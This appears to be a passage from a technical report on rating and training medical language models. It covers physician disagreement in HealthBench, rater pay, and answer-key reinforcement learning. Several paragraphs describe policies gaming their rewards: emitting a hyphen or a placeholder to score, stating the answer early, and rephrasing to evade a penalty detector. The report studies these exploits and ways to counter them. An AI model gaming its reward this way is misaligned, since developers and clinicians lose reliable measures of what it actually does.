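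| MedGUIDE | 6 experts | 500 questions, scored on five clinical criteria | 1 score per criterion |

The 186 HealthBench physicians gave about 327 verdicts each, which was enough for only two opinions on most cases. OpenAI used more physicians on far fewer items for a newer test, HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional has 525 cases, all drawn from clinicians' own work. According to the HealthBench Professional abstract, as reproduced by Wizwand, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases.

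OpenAI's private collection is much larger. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026), published in January, reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years, across 30 areas of focus. That averages about 2,300 pieces of feedback per physician, or 22 a week. By June, according to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses, and their feedback was going into rubrics. The two totals may not be comparable, because several physicians can give feedback on the same response. OpenAI does not report in either announcement how many physicians saw each response or how often they agreed.

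Training would quickly use up even this supply. Gunjal and colleagues' training pass included roughly 320,000 answers. Two ratings for each would total about 640,000, close to the number OpenAI counted in two years.

OpenAI uses its physicians for both training and testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. This saves time, but it makes the physicians' shared habits hard to detect. If most of them send too many people to hospital, the model will learn to do the same and score well for it on the test.

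### Pay, recruitment and time

Developers hire many of their raters through intermediaries such as Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories. Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, a standing advertisement, offers $115–150 an hour to physicians with board certification and an active licence. Applying takes about 20 minutes, but applicants may wait from a week to several months for a suitable project. Mercor's broader advertisement, *Medical Expert*, also covers nurses, pharmacists and other health workers, and lists rates from $60 to $180.

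Other reports give higher figures for doctors. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* found advertised rates of $110–250 an hour for Mercor's physician network, and CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* found up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is still three to four times what the company can supply, though he was speaking of all fields and has an interest in making his experts look scarce.

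Mercor's contractors are also mostly in the United States, where 80% of the 30,000 people it hired in 2025, in medicine and many other fields, were based, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News reports that the workers sign non-disclosure agreements and that job advertisements typically don't name the developer, so outsiders can rarely find out who rated a given model's answers.

The time per item varies with the task. In the ProMedical project, checking two answers takes half an hour, which comes to $58–75 a pair at $115–150 an hour. Checking the 320,000 answers from one training pass this way, as 160,000 pairs, would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 people working full time for a year. It would cost $9–12 million and provide one opinion on each pair. Simply choosing between two answers, without criteria, would be much cheaper, while writing good answers takes longer than checking them. The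 Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer research-level questions, which took about two hours each, though these were scientific rather than clinical.

Fast work can also be careless. In Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), an article about Chinese doctors who quit training medical models, one of them describes three years of labeling hospital records. A new patient's records took two or three minutes, and those of a patient with a long history could take more than 20. His daily target rose from 150 patients to 300, which leaves two minutes for each in a ten-hour day. He was labeling records rather than rating answers, and he did not yet have a physician's licence. A dataset "labeled by doctors" may include work by people like him as well as by senior specialists.

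### What scarcity does to the data

When developers spread ratings across all of medicine, some specialties get very few. MOOVE covers 76 specialties, but in an appendix Elhassan and colleagues list only three prompts in haematology and eight in emergency medicine. In one of their comparisons, haematology has the lowest average harmlessness of 15 specialties, but that average is based on three questions. They describe general surgery as a "safe haven" because none of its 41 rated answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. But if the true failure rate were 7%, a sample of 41 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty.

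Developers can supplement a small set of expert ratings by training a model to imitate the experts. Li and colleagues, citing limits on time and resources, trained a model on the 500 questions their experts had scored and used it to score the other 15,500, or 31 for every question the experts scored. The experts came from Harvard Medical School, MIT's biology department and the Harvard Stem Cell Institute, so some of them may not treat patients.

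Each question received only one score per criterion, so the scores don't show whether the experts would have agreed with one another. Li and colleagues report agreement of over 96%, but that figure comes from four people checking the scores that language models gave for language and general quality. If one of the six experts misunderstood a clinical criterion, the model may have learned the misunderstanding and applied it to thousands of questions.

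### Sending clinicians only the uncertain cases

Developers could instead have clinicians rate only the cases they are likely to disagree on and leave the rest to a model, but this requires identifying those cases in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict clinician disagreement in HealthBench from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen case of disagreement above a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best predictor reached 0.58. Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, did no better than guessing, at 0.485. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast these results with earlier work on photographs of diabetic patients' eyes, in which a predictor of expert disagreement reached 0.78.

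A predictor of rater disagreement with an AUC of 0.58 saves little work. If a developer can afford extra raters for a fifth of the cases, picking those cases at random would catch 20% of the cases where raters split. Picking the fifth with the highest predictor scores would catch about 27% at an AUC of 0.58 and about 47% at 0.78, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width for split and unanimous cases.

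Even with better prediction, a model can be confident and wrong, and clinicians would never see those cases unless developers also sent them a random sample of the ones the model had handled alone. The cases clinicians see are harder than average, so an error rate measured on them doesn't apply to the rest. HealthBench Professional has a similar limitation because it oversamples examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. These are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the pool it drew from, so scores on it probably understate how well those models answer clinicians' ordinary questions.

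Ding and colleagues had three experts judge 84 of the uncertain samples, and report that at least two experts agreed on every answer. This is no evidence of reliability, because when three people choose between two options, at least two must agree. They also report that all three experts agreed on most of the six qualities, which is more informative.

A simpler method, which needs no prediction, is to have two physicians rate every case and a third rate only those on which the first two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three on every case, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, it takes about 2.2 ratings per case instead of 3.

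### Settling disagreements in a group

Raters can also discuss their scores. Another doctor in Yicai's article graded conversations with a large Chinese internet company's health assistant. Two people scored each conversation, compared scores, and argued until they agreed on a verdict, which a team leader then reviewed. Discussion helps catch slips, because a rater who missed a warning in the last paragraph of a reply will usually concede once a colleague points it out.

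However, the final verdict doesn't show how far apart the raters began, and a senior or persuasive colleague can win the argument without being right. The same doctor described an unwritten rule against giving full marks. If raters gave too many, the team leader sent the work back, so they looked for faults even in answers they thought were good. A rule like this lowers everyone's scores together, so even very high agreement between raters would not reveal it.

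Some companies reduce disagreement by narrowing what raters may say. Huxiu's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), a repost of the article with a summary, describes a dermatologist with more than 20 years of experience who worked part-time on a skin-disease product. The company told her to diagnose only common conditions to avoid disputes about rare ones, and the diagnoses became increasingly alike. This raises agreement by discarding the knowledge a company would hire a senior dermatologist for, and a model trained on such labels has little chance to learn when to suspect a rare disease.

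Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports that Mercor's experts consult others in their field when they write a rubric, which they then use to grade answers. This consultation can settle what a good answer should contain before grading begins, but two physicians may still disagree on whether a particular answer contains it.

### Where the disagreement in HealthBench comes from

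Physicians grading HealthBench replies disagree even when they apply criteria that a group of physicians has already validated. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed all 60,896 verdicts and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Of all verdicts, 77% were "met". Two raters who each marked "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians disagreed a little under two-thirds as often as random raters would.

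The first analysis estimates how much of the variation in verdicts is due to the physician and how much to the criterion. It counts "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fits a model with an overall average, an adjustment for each physician and an adjustment for each criterion. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variance and the criterion explained 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. A physician's rate of marking criteria as met typically differed from the average by about 7 percentage points, and a criterion's rate of being marked as met typically differed by about 17.

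When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict and lenient physicians account for little of the variation.

The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the case itself. If two physicians both mark a good reply as "met" and a bad one as "not met", they agree completely, yet the difference between the replies still counts as unexplained variance. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless largely treat the figure as the share of variance due to disagreement.

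The published figures allow a rough correction for rater disagreement. When two raters each vote 0 or 1, their disagreement adds a variance equal to half the rate at which they split, or about 0.11. The unexplained variance is about 0.15, so about three-quarters of it probably reflects disagreement and the rest reflects real differences between replies.

A second analysis avoids this problem by examining which cases physicians disagreed on rather than which replies met the criteria. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in disagreement. Few criteria caused much more disagreement than others, even though some were much harder to meet. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria that require a value judgment than on factual ones, although differences in wording and length together explained only about 1.2% of the variation.

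Medical specialty was no more useful in explaining disagreement. Vascular surgery had the highest disagreement rate, at 31.8%, but that figure comes from only 44 cases, and no two specialties differed reliably once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Physicians agreed no more often on cases in their own specialty, but that test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

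### Missing facts and open medical questions

The clearest pattern involves questions with missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Borgohain and Mariathas call uncertainty "reducible" if more information or clearer wording would remove it, and "irreducible" if it would remain because medical knowledge is unsettled.

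| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Cases that split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of split cases divided by the share of unanimous ones. They are 28.0 ÷ 72.0, or 0.39, for questions with missing or unclear information and 13.2 ÷ 86.8, or 0.15, for questions without uncertainty. The odds are therefore about 2.55 times as high when information is missing or unclear.

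Real medical uncertainty made no difference to how often doctors disagreed, though one might expect them to disagree most where the evidence is weakest. This may be because many criteria are only about whether a reply acknowledges uncertainty. Two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that a reply described the evidence as mixed.

The comparison probably covers only HealthBench's theme of responding under uncertainty, because the three groups together have a split rate of 19.2%, the same rate the paper gives for that theme. It also doesn't hold the criterion fixed, and questions with missing facts may come with criteria that are harder to apply. A separate set of labels shows a weaker association in the same direction, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of those with enough, an odds ratio of 1.56.

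The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. It is hard to explain mainly because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so almost every disagreement is one vote against one. That could mean that the profession is divided or that one physician misread the reply.

No physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves. The paper cites a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies containing atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians are similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement is chance, and no description of the case could predict it.

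### What a 22.5% split rate implies

A simple model turns the split rate into an error rate. Suppose every case has one true label, and each of two physicians gets it wrong with the same probability, e, independently of the other. They split when exactly one of them is wrong, so:

$$2e(1-e) = 0.225, \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-0.45}}{2} \approx 0.13$$

Each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time. Two physicians would both be wrong in about 1.7% of cases, so roughly 2% of their unanimous labels would be false. A majority vote of three physicians would be wrong in 4.6% of cases, and a vote of five in 1.8%. A perfect judge would appear to be wrong 13% of the time if developers tested it against one physician.

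The same split rate could arise in a different situation, where 55% of cases are so clear that every physician gives the same verdict, and each physician's verdict on the other 45% is effectively a coin toss. Half of the contested cases would split, which again makes 22.5% overall. A larger panel would not settle the contested cases, because there is no underlying majority to find.

Two votes per case can't distinguish these situations, but five could, because about 13% of cases would split three to two in the first situation and about 28% would in the second. The truth probably lies between them. Even if every case does have a true label, a single error rate is too simple, because the same formula applied to the table above gives about 7% for questions without uncertainty and about 17% for those with missing or unclear information.

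### Whether there is one right label

Sometimes there is no single true label, because the question leaves out a fact and physicians who assume different things can each be right. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever without giving the child's age. The reply recommends fluids and a call to the doctor if the fever lasts, and the criterion is whether it conveys the right urgency. A physician who pictures a six-year-old marks the criterion as met. Another pictures a six-week-old, who needs to be seen urgently with any fever, and marks it as not met.

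Other disagreements are about questions with a right answer, such as whether a stated maximum dose is correct. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians on MOOVE agreed less about accuracy than about fairness or awareness of context. Accuracy is the most factual of these qualities, so some of the disagreement probably came from mistakes, although clinicians who follow different guidelines could also disagree.

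**Majority voting** works well when physicians make independent mistakes about a question with one answer. It needs at least three votes, which HealthBench rarely has. In the fever example, it would only show which age more physicians had assumed. Elhassan and colleagues also point out that sometimes only a few experts notice a hidden hazard, and majority voting can discard their votes.

Adjudication gives the physician who noticed the hazard a chance to explain it. It also helps separate mistakes, which discussion can resolve, from differences in judgment, which often remain. Developers should keep the original votes and the final verdict so that they can later tell unanimous labels from those settled by discussion. With 22.5% of cases in dispute, discussing every split would take a lot of physicians' time, so it makes sense to start with those that involve possible harm.

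A third option is to train on the spread of votes. If one of two physicians marks a 6-point criterion as met, a reward model can learn to predict 0.5, and the reply earns 3 points. Developers only have to keep both votes, because the standard loss for yes-or-no labels pushes the prediction toward 0.5 when the same reply is labeled once as "met" and once as "not met". But two votes are a crude measure of what physicians in general think. Even if 80% of physicians would mark a criterion as met, two of them will split 32% of the time, and both will mark it as not met 4% of the time.

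Averaging is also risky when the minority vote is a warning. If one physician in three considers a reply dangerous, the reply still gets two-thirds of the points. Developers could instead reject any reply that even one physician objects to, but if each of the three wrongly objects to 13% of safe replies, this rule would reject about a third of safe replies. Discussing the objections is probably better than following either rule automatically.

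The spread of votes is more clearly useful in testing. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting a model's results separately for cases where physicians agreed and cases where they split. A model whose answer matches one of two physicians' answers would then not count as simply wrong.

The last option is to rewrite the question to include the missing fact. If the parent says that the child is six weeks old, the two physicians have much less to disagree about. If rewriting brought the split rate for questions with reducible uncertainty down to the rate for questions without any, the overall rate across the three groups in the table would fall from 19.2% to about 13%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the missing information causes all of the extra disagreement.

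Rewriting also has a drawback, because real patients will still leave out such facts, and a policy trained only on complete questions isn't trained to ask for them. Developers could keep the original question and change the criterion instead. Whether a reply "conveys the right urgency" depends on the child's age, which the question omits, but two physicians can easily agree on whether the reply "asks how old the child is".

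## Rewarding answers that match a key

Exam questions avoid most of these disputes because the question writer has already supplied the relevant facts, such as the patient's age, and settled on one answer. A program can then score responses against the key, so training needs no clinicians beyond those who wrote the exam.

### From a question to an update

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a very simple form of this method in *MED-RLVR*. One of their training questions describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day, with no fever. The choices for the best treatment are five antibiotics and "None of the above", and the key is E, nitrofurantoin.

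The policy writes its reasoning between one pair of markers and its chosen letter between another. A short program gives a reward of −1 if the markers aren't in place. Otherwise it compares the letter with the key and gives 1 for a match and 0 for any other letter. The update rule then makes the whole response, including the reasoning, more or less probable. The program doesn't evaluate the reasoning, but ways of reasoning that lead to the right letter more often than others gradually become more common.

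A right answer is more informative on a question that the policy usually gets wrong than on one it usually gets right. GRPO accounts for this by having the policy answer each question several times and comparing the answers. Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, a project on medical questions with and without images, define the advantage of answer i as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

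$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and six answers match the key. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433, or −1.73.

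| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The update also limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. In the MediX-R1 settings, a good answer stops raising a token's probability once that probability is 30% higher than when the policy generated the answer, and a bad answer stops lowering it once it is 20% lower.

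PPO, the older method, needs a second network that learns to predict the reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) gives this as its reason for choosing GRPO, which made training practical on a single graphics processor (GPU).

### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the question. If the policy has a 75% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight answers will be right about 10% of the time. This rises to 66% when the chance is 95%, and to 92% when it is 99%. A policy that already answers nearly every question correctly therefore spends most of its training time writing answers that don't change it.

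One remedy is to replace tied groups during training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has groups with mixed rewards. In tests by Mullappilly and colleagues, DAPO averaged 61.0% across their benchmarks and GRPO averaged 59.7%, though the two methods also differ in other ways. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tied groups and has a judge compare the answers in pairs. A comparison counts only if the judge prefers the same answer when the order is reversed.

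Developers can also choose questions of suitable difficulty before training. *Med-R3* (2025) describes a pipeline in which DeepSeek-R1 answers each question up to 16 times and a second model scores the reasoning and the answers from 1 to 5. These scores measure how hard a question is for DeepSeek-R1, but GRPO depends on how hard it is for the policy, and that changes as the policy learns.

Some versions of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. A single correct answer among eight then gets an advantage of +0.88 instead of +2.65, and the update gives less weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or wrong. Part of the benefit of choosing questions by difficulty may therefore depend on which version a developer uses.

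### Training on multiple-choice questions

Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Training made ten passes over 10,178 questions from a version of MedQA with more than four options per question. For comparison, they trained the same model to reproduce the correct answers by supervised learning.

The two models did about equally well on new MedQA questions. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark that neither had trained on, the reinforcement-trained model scored about 8 percentage points higher. With that many questions, the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

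However, the supervised model had learned to answer without reasoning, while the other model reasoned first, so the 8 points may come partly from the reasoning rather than the reward. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on worked reasoning. The second test was new to both models, but it was still an exam, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to patients' questions.

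Zhang and colleagues report that reasoning emerged without any examples of it. They also note that the base model could already reason before training and mostly failed by not following the required format, so training may have brought out an existing ability more than it created a new one. The reasoning stayed much shorter than is usual in mathematics, and they saw no cases of the model checking its own work.

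### Taking the options away

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems*, wanted questions that a model couldn't answer by picking a letter. They collected 192,000 exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and removed those that were short, that had several right answers, or that three small models all answered correctly. They then had GPT-4o remove others that looked ambiguous and rewrite the remaining 40,000 as open questions with short reference answers.

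One question describes a woman with fever, chills and jaundice after a trip to India, and asks for the most severe complication of her condition. The original options were heart block, facial paralysis, cerebral edema (swelling of the brain) and aplastic crisis. The key was cerebral edema, the best of the four, but without the options, a doctor who recognizes malaria could reasonably answer "cerebral malaria" or "kidney failure". In the paper's illustration, the trained model reaches cerebral edema in its reasoning but gives cerebral malaria in its final response.

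GPT-4o made worked examples from half of the questions. It reasoned through each question and gave an answer. If the checker rejected the answer, GPT-4o tried again by checking its work, correcting it, going back a step or taking a new approach. It could give up to four answers before starting over and could start up to three times, for a maximum of 12 answers per question. GPT-4o then rewrote the whole search as one train of thought, with words like "hmm" and "wait".

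In one case, about a man with heart failure, GPT-4o first gave alcohol as the cause, then poor blood supply to the heart, then alcohol again. Its fourth answer, a long-standing fast heart rhythm, matched the key. The finished text reads like a doctor having second thoughts, but GPT-4o kept revising because a checker with access to the key rejected its earlier answers. A policy that copies this style will have to decide when to keep looking without access to the key.

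The other half of the questions were used for reinforcement learning with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.1, and a response that skipped the reasoning 0. Giving well-formed wrong answers 0.1 instead of 0 matters in PPO, but it would make no difference in GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between correct and wrong answers.

The resulting model, HuatuoGPT-o1, comes in two sizes. The 8-billion-parameter version started from a Llama model that averaged 55.4% on seven sets of exam questions. Training on the worked examples alone raised the average to 59.8%, and the full training raised it to 64.4%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 70.3% to 72.0% and then to 74.6%.

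Chen and colleagues also varied the worked examples for the smaller model. The table gives averages of the scores they report on five groups of questions.

| Worked examples | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final response only | 61.2% | 62.2% | 1.1 |
| Short reasoning | 61.0% | 63.6% | 2.6 |
| Long reasoning with corrections | 63.0% | 67.1% | 4.2 |

The paper reports the last gain as 3.6 points, but its scores differ by 4.2. Either way, reinforcement helped most when the model had already learned to reason at length. Both models in the bottom row reason before answering, a comparison missing from *MED-RLVR*, and the reward still adds about 4 points. Training on the original exam questions left the starting model's average almost unchanged, at 58.4% before and 58.2% after.

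The choice of training method mattered too. Starting from the same long-reasoning model, DPO reached 64.2% and RLOO reached 65.8%. PPO did best, despite needing the extra network. Chen and colleagues did not test GRPO, but RLOO compares several answers to one question in much the same way, so GRPO's popularity isn't proof that it gives the best results.

Open-ended answers also need a checker that recognizes synonyms. In 200 cases that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on answers from the first stage and 94.5% on answers from the reinforcement stage. Exact text matching was right only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time, respectively. A smaller checker that the researchers trained was right more than 90% of the time and cost far less to run.

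An error rate of 5.5% matters more as the policy improves. If a GRPO policy answers a question correctly eight times and the checker wrongly rejects one answer, that answer gets −2.65, the largest penalty in the first table. If the checker rejects 5.5% of correct answers at random, at least one false rejection will occur in 36% of groups of eight correct answers. Without the errors, these groups would have had no effect on training. Chen and colleagues found that further training could make their model worse. Checker errors are one possible cause, and a shortage of suitable questions is another.

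### Combining several rewards for free-form answers

Mullappilly and colleagues combine four signals to score free-form answers. The first is a small language model's yes-or-no judgment of whether the policy's answer matches the reference answer. The second gives a point if the embeddings of the two answers have a similarity of at least 0.8. The third checks the format, and the fourth checks that the policy correctly named the type of image, such as an X-ray.

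Format counts for 10% of the total. Of the remaining 90%, the image label counts for 5% and the two comparisons with the reference answer count for 95%, with slightly more weight on the language model's verdict than on similarity. If the comparisons are split 60:40, one of the ratios tested, the weights are about 0.10 for format, 0.05 for the image label, 0.51 for the verdict and 0.34 for similarity.

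Training on either comparison alone led to reward hacking. When the reference answer was "Renal artery", the policy wrote a single hyphen, and the similarity program gave it a full score. The language model also accepted an answer saying the largest organ in a picture was "[insert your answer here…]", though the reference answer was "Lung". MBZUAI's *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor* (2026), an article from the developers' university, quotes Mullappilly as saying that the model "actually started to learn" only when they combined the two rewards.

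The combination reduces the reward for such tricks but doesn't remove the incentive. With the weights above, a well-formatted wrong answer that exploits only the similarity program scores about 0.49, while an ordinary wrong answer scores about 0.15. So the developers also give no similarity points to answers that are very short or mostly punctuation.

Before training, the model averaged 67.5% on text questions. Training with simple text matching lowered this to 66.0%, similarity alone to 64.0%, and the language model's verdict alone to 66.6%. Combining the last two raised it to 68.6%, and using all four signals raised it to 68.7%. All the training questions came with images, so this tests transfer, but it shows that a plausible reward can make a model slightly worse on exams it didn't train for.

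The largest MediX-R1 model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 92.9% on MedQA and 78.1% on MedMCQA, strong results for an openly available model in 2026. Most of this ability probably came from the model it started from, which averaged 69.8% across all 17 benchmarks, compared with 73.6% after training. Despite doing very well on licensing questions, it scored only 49.0% on PubMedQA, which tests conclusions from research abstracts, well below the 58.6% of a rival with 8 billion parameters.

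Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach in *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*. They mix multiple-choice questions with open ones, and score the open answers by word overlap or with a language model. The mixture improved medical question answering in models of several sizes. They hypothesize that the reliable rewards from multiple-choice questions make training more stable.

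### What a key cannot detect

With four options, a policy that guesses is right 25% of the time. If it knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, it will score 70% on average. Guessing also affects training. In a group of eight random guesses, two are right on average. When exactly two are right, each gets a normalized advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. About 90% of such groups contain at least one right guess, so even a question that the policy knows nothing about usually changes the policy.

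The effects of lucky reasoning should largely cancel out over many different questions, because bad reasoning that leads to a right guess on one question will lead to wrong guesses on others. But if training repeats the same questions, the policy can memorize the answer letters. Open-ended questions almost eliminate lucky guesses, but the policy learns nothing from a question it never gets right.

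Sound and unsound reasoning also earn the same reward if they end in the same answer. In the question about the pregnant woman, a policy could choose nitrofurantoin because it is a common treatment for bladder infections, without considering the pregnancy. It would earn 1, the same as a policy that ruled out doxycycline and ciprofloxacin because of the risk to the baby. The difference would matter if she were about to give birth, when doctors avoid nitrofurantoin because it can damage the newborn's red blood cells.

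Zhang and colleagues give an example from their training run. A man with asthma and high blood pressure has sudden chest pain, and the question asks which drug to add to aspirin. The policy reasoned that he needed clopidogrel and beta-blockers, then dismissed every option except clopidogrel. The reasoning never mentions his asthma, even though beta-blockers can trigger an asthma attack. If the key is clopidogrel, this response would have earned full marks.

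Calculations have the same weakness, because two mistakes can cancel out and produce the right number. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) describes a reward for medical calculations in which a language model also checks the formula. Checking the formula covers more of the reasoning than checking only the final number, but it works only where an accepted formula exists.

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and trains a separate model to look for errors in medical reasoning using a search tool. The model is trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples of reasoning and is rewarded for telling them apart. This approach could catch the missed asthma, but it depends on accurate labels, because someone or something still has to decide which reasoning was correct.

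Some answer keys were wrong from the start, some became ambiguous when a model rewrote the question, and others are out of date. Under GRPO, if all eight answers to a question are right but contradict the key, they all get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing. But if one answer makes the same mistake as the key, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven right answers get −0.38 each, so the update strongly reinforces the mistake.

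It isn't clear how often answer keys are wrong. The filters used by Chen and colleagues removed about 152,000 of their 192,000 questions, but many of those were too short or too easy, so the number isn't an estimate of errors. Developers could estimate the error rate by having physicians re-answer a random sample without seeing the key. They should also look closely at questions where a strong policy's answers consistently differ from the key, because faulty keys are probably more common there.

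### Penalties for skipped reasoning and odd formats

The policy trained by Zhang and colleagues learned to earn the reward without reasoning as they had intended. Partway through training, it began to open its reasoning with the answer and then justify it. Later it put its reasoning before the opening marker, where the instructions didn't allow it. When the researchers tried to penalize early answers, the policy began phrasing them differently. They also tried penalizing wrong answers, which slightly lowered accuracy and made the policy state the answer early more often.

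*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) penalizes a model for stating the answer in its reasoning and for writing too much before the reasoning begins. For the first penalty, a program compares the reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is" and deducts half the similarity score if the similarity exceeds a threshold. For the second, a program counts the words before the reasoning marker and deducts a fixed amount if there are too many. The reward for a correct answer remains 1.

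Suppose the policy states the right answer immediately and the similarity is 0.8. The penalty is 0.4, so the response still earns 0.6, while a response that reasons properly but reaches the wrong answer earns 0. The penalty therefore favors reasoning only among responses with the same answer. When reasoning may not improve the answer, the policy still does better by immediately stating one that is likely to be right.

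They trained two models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two exams. The exploit rate is the share of responses in which the programs detected either behavior.

| Model and test | Accuracy: untrained / no penalties / penalties | Exploit rate: untrained / no penalties / penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MedQA | 41% / 41% / 42% | 3% / 11% / 6% |
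| Llama, MMLU-Pro health | 18% / 20% / 15% | 30% / 32% / 36% |
| Qwen, MedQA | 10% / 34% / 40% | 60% / 23% / 5% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro health | 12% / 19% / 19% | 57% / 45% / 20% |

The penalties clearly reduced the exploit rate for Qwen on both exams. For Llama, they reduced the rate on MedQA, but not below that of the untrained model. On the other exam, Llama's exploit rate rose and its accuracy fell. With only 200 questions, an accuracy near 40% is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so most of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Untrained Qwen scored 10% on MedQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in a form the program could read. Some of its improvement therefore probably comes from formatting its answers correctly rather than from choosing better ones.

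The exploit rate is also measured with the same kind of detector used for the penalties. A policy that learned to give away the answer in words the detector doesn't recognize would appear to have stopped exploiting the reward, as happened when Zhang and colleagues tried a penalty. Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare responses, and the raters chose the penalized Llama model more than five times as often as the untrained one. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the untrained model hadn't received any of the other training either.

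When a model gives its answer first, its reasoning becomes a justification written after the fact, so a clinician who reads it to check the answer may trust it too much. Answering first is not dangerous in itself, and a doctor may do the same.

### How far exam rewards can go

The best argument for this method is that it scores answers quickly. In the MediX-R1 run, the policy wrote about 510,000 answers, and all of training took about 25 hours on eight GPUs. One expert would need decades to check that many answers against full criteria. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, argues that language models used as judges disagree with clinicians, so rewards should, wherever possible, rest on criteria that a program can verify.

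The claim that training with a key is stable is harder to defend, because a program that compares letters can score consistently without making training stable. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in every GRPO configuration tested. That project rewarded free-text answers for using the same medical concepts as the key, a looser test than matching a letter, so the collapse may be due more to the reward than to GRPO.

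There is good evidence that the gains carry over to other exams, but not that they carry over to medical advice. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. both measured transfer with other sets of exam questions. Zhang et al. acknowledge that multiple-choice questions don't represent conversations or open-ended answers, and *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that success on such questions does not imply safe practice.

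Exam questions also provide less and less training signal for the strongest models. Harder exams would help for a while, and smaller models can still learn plenty from the existing ones. But harder exams would mostly test rarer knowledge, which isn't what's missing when an answer doesn't tell a patient to call an ambulance.

It makes more sense to use answer keys for the parts of medicine that have them, such as doses, drug interactions and calculations, and to train the rest of an answer with something else. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba system that takes this approach. Its developers first train its reasoning with verifiable rewards, then use a second round of reinforcement learning to reward honesty, helpfulness, consistency and compliance.

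## Turning written criteria into a reward

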